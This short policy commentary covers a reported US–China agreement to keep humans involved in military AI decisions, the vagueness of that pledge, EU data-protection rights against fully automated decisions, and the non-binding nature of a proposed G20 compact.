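Trump and Xi did agree on military AI, by the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. "Involved" could mean very little. For example, an officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each.

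None of these statements creates a legal duty to keep people in control, though some older law does in a narrow way. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection rules have given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. Someone refused a loan by a computer can often ask for a person to review the case. This protects individuals from particular decisions but gives citizens no say over what the bank's AI is for. The Manchester Compact could go further, but G20 agreements are political promises, so even a signed compact would bind companies only where national parliaments turned it into law.
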